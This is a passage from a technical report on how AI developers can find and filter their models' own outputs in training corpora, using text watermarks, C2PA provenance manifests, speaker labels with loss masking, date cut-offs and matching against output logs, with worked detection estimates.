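The Commission wrote these rules to help people judge whether the material they see is authentic, and their use for filtering training data is a by-product. Marks on text generated in the EU help a reader in France even if the same model's text is unmarked in Brazil, but a web crawler collects both, and a watermark filter would miss the unmarked text.

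Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms that this transition period has ended, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. It is too early to tell how strictly authorities will enforce it. According to Desmarais's *AI Text Watermarking*, the law sets no clear benchmark for how well a watermark must work, so it is unclear whether a mark that often fails on short or edited text is good enough.

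### Where providers apply their marks

Google, which started first, has watermarked Gemini's text with SynthID since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. Information Age reports that Google marks "most" of its AI-generated text, without saying what the rest is.

Anthropic watermarks text from its supported models wherever it offers them, including through its programming interface (API), its coding tool and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It marks text worldwide because, as it said in August, it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. It said it would continue to evaluate other approaches, so a future version could cover less text.

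On 3 December, the day after the deadline, the table of models in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including older ones such as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released without a watermark. Text from six of the older models may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes any of three settings that control how randomly the software picks tokens. Anthropic doesn't say how much of these models' text is generated with changed settings.

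OpenAI's watermark covers much less text. On 5 October the company announced that it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding product Codex for users in the EU over the coming weeks. API customers anywhere can switch the watermark on for select models, but it is off by default. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI did not name those models or explain what makes ChatGPT or Codex text eligible. The company said that starting in one region gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". It also had a commercial reason for caution. In 2024 it decided against watermarking ChatGPT's text after almost 30% of users in a company survey said they would use the service less if it did.

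| Provider | Text marked by default | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Most of its AI-generated text, including Gemini's since 2024 | An unspecified remainder |
| Anthropic | Supported models, worldwide | Text written before a model gained support; six older models with changed settings |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU | All other regions; API text unless the customer opts in |

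These differences matter more to a corpus filter than any difference between the watermarking methods. Suppose that EU users receive a fifth of everything ChatGPT writes, and that only their text is marked. Even a perfect detector could then catch at most a fifth of ChatGPT's text, and a detector that catches 80% of marked passages would catch 16% of all its passages.

### Older text and open-weight models

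The web also holds almost four years of unwatermarked ChatGPT text, from the launch in November 2022 to OpenAI's October announcement. Providers can't add a watermark to this text afterwards, because the mark depends on how the software chose each word and the copies are on other people's websites.

How much of a model's own output a watermark filter would miss depends on when the model came out. A Claude model launched after 2 August 2026 has had a watermark from its first day, so the unmarked Claude text on older pages comes from its predecessors. Claude Opus 4.5 came out earlier, and some of its own text is unmarked. Text by a predecessor often has similar habits to the model's own, though it isn't strictly the model's output. Hubinger and colleagues also warned that text from a close predecessor can bring something like self-reference into the training data.

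Anyone can run a copy of an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. Google has made SynthID Text open source, and a production-grade version is available in Transformers, a widely used software library for running such models. But watermarking is a separate step in the software that runs the model, so each user decides whether to include it. According to Hamit, the EU rules also don't cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The developer therefore can't count on finding watermarks in text from copies that other people run.

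### Length and subject

Even watermarked text may escape detection. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. OpenAI measured some of these limitations in tests of its textGrain watermark, with the detector set to a target false-positive rate of 1%. Search Engine Journal reports the following results.

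| Marked passages | Words replaced with synonyms | Detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 200 tokens, subjects such as psychology | None | about 80% |
| 400 tokens, subjects such as psychology | None | about 95% |
| 400 tokens, English, editing test | None | about 92% |
| 400 tokens, English, editing test | 10% | 66% |
| 400 tokens, English, editing test | 25% | 17% |

All the passages answered questions from ELI5, a dataset drawn from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The editing test was a separate scenario, so its starting rate for 400 tokens is different. Desmarais reports 66% for the lighter edit, but ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026) gives 62%.

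OpenAI published no result for passages of fewer than 200 tokens, but its figures allow an estimate. The evidence in a marked text grows in proportion to its length, while chance variation grows only with the square root of the length. A detection rate of 80% at 200 tokens means that marked passages score, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above unmarked ones. At 100 tokens the gap would be about 2.2 standard deviations, and the detector would catch 47% of marked passages. At 50 tokens it would catch 23%. The same method predicts 98% at 400 tokens, slightly more than the 95% OpenAI measured, so these estimates are approximate.

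A short passage may not contain enough evidence of a watermark, and more computation can't create it. Xiang Li, a co-author of textGrain's technical report, told Desmarais that this is a "basic limitation" of text watermarks.

Explanations of psychology are well suited to watermarking because the same idea can be worded in many ways. OpenAI reported "substantially lower" detection rates for mathematics, but the text of its announcement gives no percentages, according to Rijo.

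Code, like mathematics, is difficult to watermark because a program often has to be exact to run. Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reports that OpenAI's marking in the EU covers code as well as prose. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of its watermark than some other kinds of text, and that the mark can appear where the choice of words is arbitrary, as in comments that explain the program. The detector may therefore miss the watermark in a long file with few comments, even though the software applied it throughout.

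Missed quotations do little harm because they contain almost nothing of the model's own. *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a user asking for Shakespeare's most famous saying. The best answer is "To be, or not to be".

Code that the filter misses can still contain the model's own habits. Suppose a model nearly always picks the same one of two suitable software libraries. It makes that choice in one or two tokens, and the choice determines much of the code that follows. Each file gives the detector very little evidence, but the preference could appear in millions of files, which may together influence a later model more than their weak watermarks suggest.

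### Editing and translation

In OpenAI's test, replacing one word in ten lowers detection by more than a quarter, because each replacement affects several positions. The detector's calculation at each position uses the preceding tokens, so if one of them has changed, the calculation no longer matches the one made when the model wrote the text.

If the calculation uses the two preceding tokens, a position provides evidence only if its own token and both tokens before it are unchanged. If 10% of tokens change at random, all three are unchanged at 73% of positions (0.9³). If 25% change, all three are unchanged at only 42%.

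A moderate loss of evidence can greatly reduce detection because the threshold is fixed. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a passage must score about 2.3 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. A detection rate of 92% implies an average score of about 3.7. With 73% of the evidence left, the average drops to 2.7 and the detector catches about 65% of passages. With 42% left, it drops to 1.6 and the detector catches about 23%. These results are close to OpenAI's 66% and 17%, but the agreement is partly luck because the calculation treats words as tokens and assumes the evidence is equally strong in every passage.

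A developer could catch more of the edited passages with a looser threshold. The same approximation suggests that if the false-positive rate rose to 5%, detection would increase from 66% to about 86% after the lighter edit and from 17% to about 39% after the heavier one.

People also tend to edit differently from the test, which spread its changes through the text. Someone who adapts a model's answer for a newsletter may rewrite the opening and leave the rest alone. If the opening is a quarter of the text, about three quarters of the positions stay intact and the estimated detection rate is 68%, so OpenAI's figure of 17% is probably too pessimistic for this kind of editing.

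Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of its watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. Theoretical work suggests that, under plausible assumptions, no watermark can survive every possible rewrite that preserves a text's quality.

Translation replaces nearly every word, so it usually destroys the original mark. The Decoder (2024) reported that an earlier, unreleased OpenAI detector worked well on paraphrased text but poorly on translated text. If Claude writes an article in English and a person or another company's software translates it into Polish, Anthropic's detector will probably miss the Polish version, but if Claude does the translation, the Polish text carries a new mark.

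### Mixed documents

A watermarked passage is harder to detect inside a longer human text, because the human part adds chance variation but no evidence of the watermark. Suppose someone pastes 400 tokens of a model's answer into an essay and writes the other 1,600 tokens. A detector that would catch the passage alone 95% of the time would flag the whole essay only about 29% of the time. The search for watermarked passages described earlier reduces this problem.

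Even when a filter finds the marked passage in an essay, the writer's own paragraphs may no longer make sense if it deletes only that passage. Deleting the whole essay would also remove those paragraphs, which make up four fifths of the text.

### Human writing that carries a mark

A watermark shows that a model processed a text, not that the model wrote it. According to OpenAI, textGrain "doesn’t say who originally wrote the text or who owns it". Anthropic says text can carry its mark even if the ideas or the text originally came from elsewhere, because people often use Claude to proofread, translate or summarise.

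Suppose a nurse writes an essay in Portuguese about working nights and asks Claude to translate it into English. The experiences and argument are hers, but Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries a full watermark. A filter would remove it as readily as an essay Claude made up.

Proofreading by Claude can leave a watermark, but light proofreading will seldom leave enough of one for the detector to find. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned that a text may trigger the detector even if Claude only proofread it, and Anthropic's support page says that proofread text can carry a mark. Anthropic's August explanation adds that if a user asks only for corrections to grammar and punctuation, the watermark exists only in those corrections, which may be too few to register.

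A model that returns a corrected essay generates the whole essay again, including the parts it didn't change. But when it copies a sentence, each next word is almost certain and so carries almost no watermark signal. Suppose the essay has 1,000 tokens and the model makes 15 corrections, each an even choice between two words. With the Gumbel sampling method described earlier, these choices add about 7.5 to the detector's total, compared with a standard deviation of about 32 from chance. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probability that the detector flags the essay rises only from 1% to about 2%. Many real corrections, such as fixing a misspelling, leave the model no choice of word and add even less.

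The more the model rewrites a person's text, the more likely the detector is to flag it. The human writing that a filter removes for this reason comes disproportionately from people who write in a second language or publish in translation, whereas the documents it flags by chance are a random sample. Removing this writing makes their knowledge and opinions rarer in the retraining corpus. OpenAI raised a related concern in 2024, when it said that its detector could unfairly affect non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing. A stricter threshold won't solve this, because the detector has correctly found a watermark.

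Whether a developer should remove such texts depends on the reason for filtering. A developer who wants a model that never learns to predict AI-written text must remove the nurse's translated essay. There is a better case for keeping it if the aim is to limit collective influence, since the translating model supplied the wording but not the subject or the argument. If the Portuguese original is also online, the developer can train on that and discard the translation.

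### Whether providers use their detectors as filters

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are not known to have said publicly that they use their watermark detectors to filter training data. Anthropic's two pages about its watermark don't mention this use. Anthropic gives compliance with EU law as its reason for marking, and it offers the detector to regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and some companies that must check their own Claude outputs. OpenAI offers its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations.

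These restrictions apply to outsiders, but each provider holds its own key and could scan a corpus without telling anyone, so a provider's silence is weak evidence about whether it has done so. The restrictions do make it harder for one developer to remove another's text. Anthropic's key can't identify text from other companies' models, and other developers can't scan for Claude's text unless Anthropic grants them access.

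A detector's false positives matter little when filtering training data, although OpenAI warned in 2024 that even a low false-positive rate would produce many in total across large volumes of text. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a corpus containing one billion human documents would lose ten million and keep 990 million.

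## Provenance records attached to text and data

A provenance record is information about where a text came from, such as signed metadata in a file, a speaker label in a conversation log, or the date on which an archive saved a page. Unlike a watermark, which is part of the wording, the record is separate from the text. It therefore works as well for a mathematical proof or a two-line reply as for a long essay, but it is lost when someone copies only the words.

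### Signed manifests

The leading standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta and Microsoft. The group's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, defines a signed record called a manifest.

Suppose a chatbot draws a rose and saves the picture as a PNG file. The software first writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file, such as which program created it and what edits followed. One assertion contains a hash of the file's contents. The software then lists the assertions in a claim and signs it with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which the software embeds in the file. OpenAI and Google also include a standard term for AI-generated content, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*.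 IPTC, the International Press Telecommunications Council, sets metadata standards for the news media.

To check the manifest, a program uses the public key in the signer's certificate to confirm that nobody has altered the claim, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted issuers. It then recalculates the file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) explains that changing a single bit of the picture changes the hash, so the manifest no longer matches the file. The hash can leave out parts of a file, though. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises this because the program can't detect changes in those parts, which may include metadata such as a caption or a date.

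A valid manifest shows who vouched for a file. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that a manifest is only as trustworthy as its signer. This is a small problem for a developer looking for its own outputs, because the developer is the signer. It can search a corpus for its own signature, which also separates its outputs from those of other companies. It can also use manifests that no longer match their files. If someone has cropped a generated picture, the hash check fails, but the signature is still good evidence that the picture came from the developer's model.

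### Manifests for text

The May 2025 version of the C2PA specification covers images, audio, video, PDFs, e-books and office documents, but not plain text. For formats that can't hold a manifest, C2PA's implementation guidance suggests keeping it in a separate online store. Later versions include text. Version 2.4 offers three methods for text, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Encypher helped write this part of the standard and sells services based on it.

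| Kind of text | Where the manifest goes | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | A script or link in the page's code, outside the visible text | Copying the visible words; text extraction |
| Source code and other structured files | A block in a comment or at the top of the file | Copying part of the file; deleting comments |
| Plain text | Invisible characters at the end of the text | Copying a passage without the end; deleting unusual characters |

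The plain-text method uses variation selectors, invisible characters that normally set which form of the preceding character is displayed. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can write any manifest as a string of invisible characters. A 5,000-byte manifest would add 5,000 characters to a 300-word answer, which has only about 1,800.

Encypher claims that these characters survive copying and pasting. They do so only if every program that handles the text keeps them, and there are reasons to remove them. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard that the method breaks the standard's rules for variation selectors. A developer preparing a corpus would also want to delete thousands of meaningless characters. According to the software documentation *c2pa_unstructured_text*,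 the C2PA specification recommends the method only where no other is feasible.

Chatbots don't necessarily use any of these methods. Anthropic attaches manifests to files that Claude generates, such as PNG and JPEG images, but Claude's text carries a watermark instead. The answer about black spots that the gardener pasted into her blog would therefore not have had a manifest in the first place.

### How much metadata survives

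The best measurements of how often provenance records survive concern images and video. Every month, IPTC's Metawatch project examines the main photographs of up to 20 recent articles on each of several hundred news sites. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) reports that 89.3% of the photographs had no embedded metadata in September 2026, compared with 80% in a 2018 study by the company IMATAG. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports that in November, only 0.54% of 7,350 images, or about 40, had a C2PA manifest.

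These figures don't separate photographs that lost their metadata from photographs that never had any. The Washington Post tested for the loss directly in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). It generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the video had a manifest, and posted it on eight social platforms, all of which removed the manifest. One video is a small sample, but the platforms were using their default settings, so other uploads probably lost their manifests too.

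The few manifests that survive are usually intact. Of the 15 that Metawatch found in July, 13 were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its image, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026). Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website. Lost manifests are therefore probably a much larger problem for a filter than damaged ones.

A platform can also use a manifest to add its own visible label. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes an audit in which a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67% of them, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Some files had no manifest when posted, and Pinterest recognised OpenAI's manifests but not Google's. A crawler could collect these labels, but it would miss much of the generated material.

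Even if a manifest reaches the web page, corpus preparation can remove it. Before training on a page, developers run an extractor, a program that pulls the main text from the page's code. *AICC* (2025) lists the extractors behind four large open corpora: Trafilatura for RefinedWeb and FineWeb, and Resiliparse for DCLM and Dolma. According to The Decoder's *Current language model training leaves large parts of the internet*, extraction removes hidden elements along with menus and styling. It would probably also remove a manifest in the page's code.

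Checking the hash after extraction wouldn't work either, because the extracted text differs from the page the publisher signed. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) found that extractors vary considerably in how they handle tables and code blocks. The developer should instead look for manifests in the original page code and store the result with the extracted text. This would take little compute, because it only requires searching each page for a few fixed strings, but it can't recover a manifest that someone removed before publication.

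### Speaker labels in conversation logs

A provider's conversation logs have a much more reliable record of provenance. The provider's software generated the model's answers, so it can label every token with certainty, even in short answers and code that carry almost no watermark.

Many programming interfaces require the customer's software to resend the whole conversation with each new message, so the customer can edit or invent the model's earlier turns. A provider should therefore label tokens when the model generates them, and not rely on the labels in later requests.

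The provider could then delete the model's turns before training, but many user messages make no sense without them. Loss masking keeps the turns as context without training the model to write them. In ordinary training, the model predicts each token from everything before it, and the software adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly it predicted. With masking, the loss is

*L* = −Σ *m*ₜ ln *p*ₜ

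where *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave to token *t*, and *m*ₜ is 0 for tokens the model wrote and 1 for all others. The model still reads its earlier answer, but gets no credit for predicting it.

Suppose a woman asks for help naming her bakery, using 15 tokens. The model suggests three names in 120 tokens, and she replies in another 15. Masking leaves 30 of the 150 tokens to train on, all of which she typed. Her reply can still carry something over from the answer in several ways:

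- She quotes it: "Is The Copper Whisk already taken?" The model's exact words are now in a user turn, where the mask doesn't apply.
- She follows it: "I've registered the second one. What should I put on the menu?" She repeats none of the wording, but the model has influenced her decision and her next question.
- She reacts against it: "These all sound like hotel bars. I want something plain." The words are her own, but she wouldn't have written them without seeing the list.

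Speaker labels can't remove the last two kinds of influence, because the users wrote those words themselves. The quotation has less effect, though, if the model's answer stays in the context. With the list as context, the model might give "Whisk" a probability of 90% after "The Copper". Training raises a correct token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, so the increase here is proportional to 0.1. If the developer had deleted the answer, the probability might be only 0.1%, and the increase would be about ten times as large. The model would also learn that people come up with this name unprompted. Masking the answer is therefore better than deleting it, at least when the user quotes it in the same conversation.

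The mask doesn't catch a model's answer that a user pastes into a new conversation, as the gardener did with her newsletter. A speaker label shows who sent a message, which isn't always who wrote it. Finding these passages requires searching the model's past outputs.

Masking a model's own outputs also reverses the usual way of training a model to answer questions, in which developers mask the user's turns and train on the assistant's turns. A model trained on a log with every answer masked can learn what people ask and how they reply, but it gets no examples of good answers. The developer has to get those elsewhere, for example by paying people to write them.

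Masking is also useful outside conversation logs. If a watermark detector finds a marked passage in a human-written essay, the developer can mask the passage and train on the rest, so the writer's own paragraphs keep their context.

### Dates

An archive from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 contains little text written by language models. It contains some machine-written text, because earlier language models and translation software were already in use, but nothing by a model released later.

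A developer who only wants to exclude a model's own outputs can use a later cut-off date. A model released in September 2026 wrote none of the pages that a crawler saved in 2025. Those pages may contain text by its predecessors, so the date depends on whether the developer also wants to exclude that text.

Either cut-off leaves the model's knowledge out of date. In December 2026, a corpus that ends in November 2022 lacks four years of news, science and software documentation. The later cut-off, at the model's release, loses less, but it excludes all the newer text a developer needs to update the model.

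A compromise is to take most of the corpus from old archives and a small part from the recent web. If the previous model wrote 7% of recent pages, as in the earlier estimate, and recent pages make up a tenth of the corpus, its output is 0.7% of the whole. This average understates its share of the material on recent subjects, because nearly everything the new model learns about an event in 2026 comes from the recent pages, 7% of which the previous model wrote.

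A developer also needs each page's publication date, because the crawl date shows only when a program fetched the page. Pew estimated AI authorship at about 10% for the whole July 2026 snapshot and over a third for pages published since ChatGPT's release. If few of the older pages show signs of AI, these estimates suggest that at most about 30% of the snapshot's pages date from after the release. Discarding the whole snapshot because it is recent would therefore lose a large amount of older writing, although earlier archives hold copies of some of it.

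The publication date on a page isn't reliable either. A site owner can use a model to rewrite a 2015 article and leave the old date in place, or put a new date on an unchanged article.

An archived copy is much stronger evidence of a text's age than the date shown on its page. If an archive saved a paragraph in 2021, no model released after 2021 wrote it. A developer can therefore compare recent pages with old snapshots and keep passages that appear in both. A manifest with a trusted timestamp can provide similar evidence by showing that the file existed at a certain time. However, few texts have one, and nobody can add a trusted 2021 timestamp now.

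### Certifying human writing

For recent text, a developer can look for evidence that a person wrote it. One way is to license articles from a publisher whose contract guarantees human authorship. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using such guarantees, among other safeguards, alongside manifests. The developer can also accept only text signed by a trusted author or organisation. The simplest method is to use an allowlist of websites the developer trusts.

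Provenance records don't directly show how someone wrote a text. A camera can sign a photograph as it takes it, but a keyboard can't detect whether the person typing is composing a sentence or copying one from a chatbot. An author can sign a generated article as easily as her own. Allowlists have a similar weakness, since a trusted site may start using AI without announcing it. Choosing sites carefully can still help, since Pew found far fewer signs of AI authorship on .edu and .gov pages than on .com pages. But a corpus limited to .edu and .gov pages would contain few restaurant reviews, recipes or discussions of football.

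In engineering, a system fails open if a fault lets everything through and fails closed if a fault keeps everything out. A filter that removes text marked as machine-generated fails open, because it keeps any generated text that has lost its mark. A filter that accepts only text certified as human-written fails closed, because it discards any human writing without a certificate.

The difference is large when records are rare. Suppose that in the earlier invented corpus of 900,000 documents by humans and 100,000 by the model, 5% of the model's documents still have a manifest, 5% of the human documents have a certificate, and people have falsely certified 0.5% of the model's documents as human.

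| Rule | Human documents kept | Own outputs kept | Residual share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep everything | 900,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| Remove documents with a machine-text record | 900,000 | 95,000 | 9.5% |
| Keep only documents certified as human | 45,000 | 500 | 1.1% |

Removing marked documents discards no human writing, but it barely changes the share of the model's documents left in the data. The records would have to stay attached to 90% of the model's documents for this method to reduce that share to 1.1%. Certification reduces it to 1.1% immediately, but discards 855,000 human documents.

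A developer could try to avoid this loss by keeping every document and training on the certified ones more often. In this example, however, using each certified document four times and every other document once reduces the model's share only from 10% to 8.9%, because uncertified documents still make up most of the corpus.

Someone passing off generated text as their own has a reason to remove a machine-text record and, if developers pay for certified human writing, to obtain a false certificate. Even a small rate of false certification matters when genuine certificates are rare. If the rate in this example rose from 0.5% to 5%, the model's share of the certified corpus would be 10%, the same as with no filter.

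Certification would also probably exclude some kinds of human writing more than others. Metawatch's figures for photographs suggest that adoption can be uneven. In September, only 7.7% of the images had a credit or copyright line. In November, 377 of 477 publishers had no IPTC metadata on any image in the sample. Certificates for text would probably be most common among large publishers and professional authors, and rare among forum users and people writing in languages with few publishers. Young and colleagues raise the same concern about genuine photographs and recordings, and call for research into how to keep people from dismissing them merely because they have no manifest.

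## Matching candidate text against logs of past outputs

A provider can also recognise its model's text by comparing the corpus with a log of the model's past outputs. This method needs neither a watermark nor metadata, so it can find passages that someone copied without the metadata or that the model wrote before the provider introduced watermarking. It works only if the provider logged the output and enough of the original wording survives.

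The provider calculates fingerprints from each output, which are short numbers that stand for the text or parts of it. The process has three steps:

1. When the model finishes an answer, software normalises the text by removing formatting, punctuation and extra spaces and changing capitals to lower case.
2. The software calculates the fingerprints and adds them to an index.
3. Before training, the developer normalises every candidate document in the same way, calculates its fingerprints and looks them up.

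Without normalisation, trivial differences in formatting would hide a match. For example, a logged answer about black spots on roses might use asterisks to mark bold type and have straight apostrophes, while the copy on a gardener's blog has actual bold type and curly apostrophes.

Developers already use most of these tools to remove duplicate pages. *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2024) reports that near-duplicates make up 14% to 52% of large web corpora, and that the developers of GPT-3 and Llama 3 removed them with MinHash, a method explained below. Removing a model's own outputs differs from removing duplicates in that the developer discards every copy of a text instead of keeping one.

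### Exact hashes

The simplest fingerprint is a hash of the whole answer, but any change to the text, even an added greeting, prevents a match.

Hashing each paragraph separately is more reliable. CCNet, a program that helped prepare the training data for Meta's Llama models, splits pages at line breaks and hashes each piece, according to Khan and colleagues. If the gardener copies four paragraphs intact and rewrites a fifth, the first four still match. But the method fails if the gardener replaces even one word in every paragraph with a synonym.

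### Long sequences and Bloom filters

A developer can instead look for long runs of words that appear in both the candidate text and the logs. A 400-word answer contains 388 overlapping sequences of 13 words, and changing one word alters at most 13 of them.

A Bloom filter stores these sequences compactly. It starts as a long row of zeros. To add a sequence, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which picks a position in the row. It then writes a 1 at each of those positions. To look up a sequence, the software checks the positions that the same functions pick for it. A zero at any of them proves that the sequence isn't in the filter. If they all hold a 1, the sequence is probably there, but other sequences may have filled those positions by coincidence.

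A well-tuned Bloom filter needs −ln ε / (ln 2)² bits per sequence, regardless of the sequence's length, for a false-hit rate of ε per lookup. *Data Portraits* (2023), which uses Bloom filters to document what training datasets contain, stores 50-character sequences at about 14 bits each. *StarCoder* (2023) describes such a filter for the training data of an open code model. The filter takes up 26 GB, about 3% of the size of the data.

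By the formula, 14 bits per sequence gives a false hit about once in 800 lookups. That is good enough for checking one sentence, but a 400-word human-written document requires 388 lookups, and about 37% of such documents would have at least one false hit. With 29 bits, false hits occur about once in a million lookups and affect 1 in 2,600 documents of that length.

The developer can also require more than one match. Khan and colleagues describe two pipelines, Dolma's and DataComp-LM's, that remove a paragraph when the share of its sequences already in the filter exceeds a set threshold.

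### MinHash

MinHash estimates how much two texts overlap as a whole. It treats each text as a set of short sequences, here of five words. The overlap, *J*, is the number of sequences that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either.

Calculating *J* for every pair of documents would take far too long. MinHash instead hashes each sequence to a number and keeps only the smallest number for each text. The smallest number across two texts is equally likely to come from any of their distinct sequences. The two texts have the same smallest number only if that sequence appears in both, which happens with probability *J*.

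The software repeats this with, for example, 100 hash functions and divides the 100 results into 20 bands of five. Two texts match if all five numbers agree in at least one band. With *r* numbers in each of *b* bands, the probability of a match is

1 − (1 − *J*^*r*)^*b*

With 20 bands of five numbers each (*b* = 20, *r* = 5), the probability of reporting a match is over 99.9% for an overlap of 0.8, 47% for 0.5 and 0.6% for 0.2. Shorter bands catch weaker overlaps but produce more false matches. For example, a human article might share eight stock phrases with each of a million logged answers, an overlap of about 0.01. The software would report about 5,000 matches with 50 bands of two numbers, but probably none with 20 bands of five.

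The index stores one key for each band, so looking up a document means looking up 20 keys. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes an index that keeps these keys in sorted lists on disk. It processed a billion documents in about 1.75 hours, not counting the time to calculate the keys, and the company Zyphra has used it on more than 30 billion. Khan and colleagues put the keys in Bloom filters instead, and estimate that 10 billion documents would take 590 GB, compared with 46 TB for a conventional MinHash index. Their filters must be planned for a maximum number of documents, which an output log may exceed because it grows for as long as the model is in use. Yang and colleagues found that false positives increase beyond that maximum.

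### What survives editing

The table shows estimates of how well each method recognises a 400-token answer after someone has edited it. The estimates are calculated rather than measured, on the assumption that each token is a word and that every word has the same chance of being replaced, independently of the others.

| | 10% of words changed | 25% of words changed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5-word sequences intact | 59% | 24% |
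| Overlap *J* | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Chance of a MinHash match (*r* = 5, *b* = 20) | 23% | 0.1% |
| 13-word sequences expected intact, out of 388 | 99 | 9 |
| Chance that at least one 13-word sequence is intact | almost 100% | 92% |

After the lighter edit, a 5-word sequence survives only if all five words do, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. The overlap, *J*, is lower because each edit also creates new sequences, which count towards the total. If a share *s* of the original sequences survives, *J* is *s* / (2 − *s*), which here is 0.42.

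MinHash thus misses most answers with one word in ten changed, and nearly all of those with one in four changed. Long-sequence lookup still finds most heavily edited answers, whereas detection of OpenAI's watermark fell to 17% after a similar edit. Heavily edited answers contain an average of nine surviving sequences, but these tend to overlap, because one run of 15 unchanged words contains three of them. As a result, 8% of heavily edited answers contain none.

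The provider can cut the index to about a thirteenth of its size by storing only every 13th sequence, so that the stored sequences don't overlap. It would still check every sequence in the candidate document against the index. A lightly edited answer would still almost certainly match, but the chance of finding a heavily edited one would drop from 92% to about 51%.

MinHash also often misses answers inside longer documents. If someone pastes an unedited 400-word answer into an essay and writes the other 1,600 words, the overlap is only about 0.2, and MinHash finds a match about 0.6% of the time, even though the essay contains all 388 of the answer's 13-word sequences. The developer could calculate MinHash fingerprints for separate passages of the essay, but a Bloom filter avoids the problem. As *DataComp-LM* (2024) notes, MinHash compares documents with each other, while a Bloom filter compares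 a document with everything already in the filter. A Bloom filter can therefore detect a page that someone assembled from twenty different conversations.

### Searching by meaning

A thorough paraphrase of an output may keep none of its long word sequences, so the provider needs a search that tolerates different wording. For example, the provider can compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network calculates from a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The provider stores an embedding of every output, then looks for the one closest to each candidate document's embedding.

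*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) tests this approach against DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model built for the study that can rewrite several sentences together and change their order. The paper compares an embedding search with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones.

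In a small test with 3,000 stored answers from GPT2-XL, an older language model, BM25 detected 97.8% of the most heavily paraphrased answers, the embedding search detected 87.7%, and a green-list watermark detector detected 55.8%. BM25 probably did well because names, numbers and technical terms tend to survive a paraphrase. For example, it would be hard to paraphrase an article on black spot without using the words "fungus", "leaves" and "roses".

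Their largest test used two databases, each with 15 million outputs from a fine-tuned version of Google's T5-XXL model. They set the threshold so that the search wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts. BM25 then detected 97.3% of paraphrased outputs using the database based on Project Gutenberg books and 80.4% using the one based on Wikipedia.

Larger databases make detection harder because a human-written text is more likely to resemble something in them. When the Wikipedia database grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, detection fell from 90.0% to 80.4%, about 2.5 percentage points for each doubling. If that rate continued, detection would be about 57% with 10 billion outputs. This extrapolation is crude because detection on the Gutenberg texts fell by only one point over the same range, and a better search method might improve both results.

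These are early results, and no larger public test of retrieval against paraphrases appears to have followed. Krishna and colleagues calculated that collecting a billion ChatGPT answers would cost about $1 million, and said that only a provider with its own database was likely to run a test of that size. The far larger trials by Yang and colleagues show that searching for near-copies is practical, but they didn't involve paraphrases.

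Retrieval also works less well on short passages. With 2 million stored outputs, BM25 recognised fewer than a quarter of paraphrases from their first 20 words, and its performance began to level off at around 50 words. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites a finding that five rounds of paraphrasing can reduce retrieval's accuracy by 75%. It adds that the text may lose its original meaning after so many rounds, in which case failing to match it isn't necessarily an error.

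Search time may be a bigger obstacle for a corpus filter. Krishna and colleagues estimated that one search through a month of ChatGPT's outputs, at 2023 volumes, would take 130 seconds on a laptop. Checking a billion documents would then take one laptop about 4,100 years. Faster hardware and approximate search would greatly reduce that time. Dates also narrow the search, since a page crawled in March can't contain an answer from April. Even so, it would make sense to run the fast lookups on the whole corpus first and search by meaning only where the developer has another reason for suspicion.

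### Human text in the log

A match shows that the model produced the same words, but the model may have copied them from existing text. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found that 8–15% of the text models write in ordinary use overlaps with online passages of at least 50 characters. In the most extreme cases, nearly the whole answer matched existing text. Requiring longer matches reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *ParaPO* (2025) reports that 8.7% of the open model Tulu3-8B's creative writing consisted of 11-word sequences from its pretraining data.

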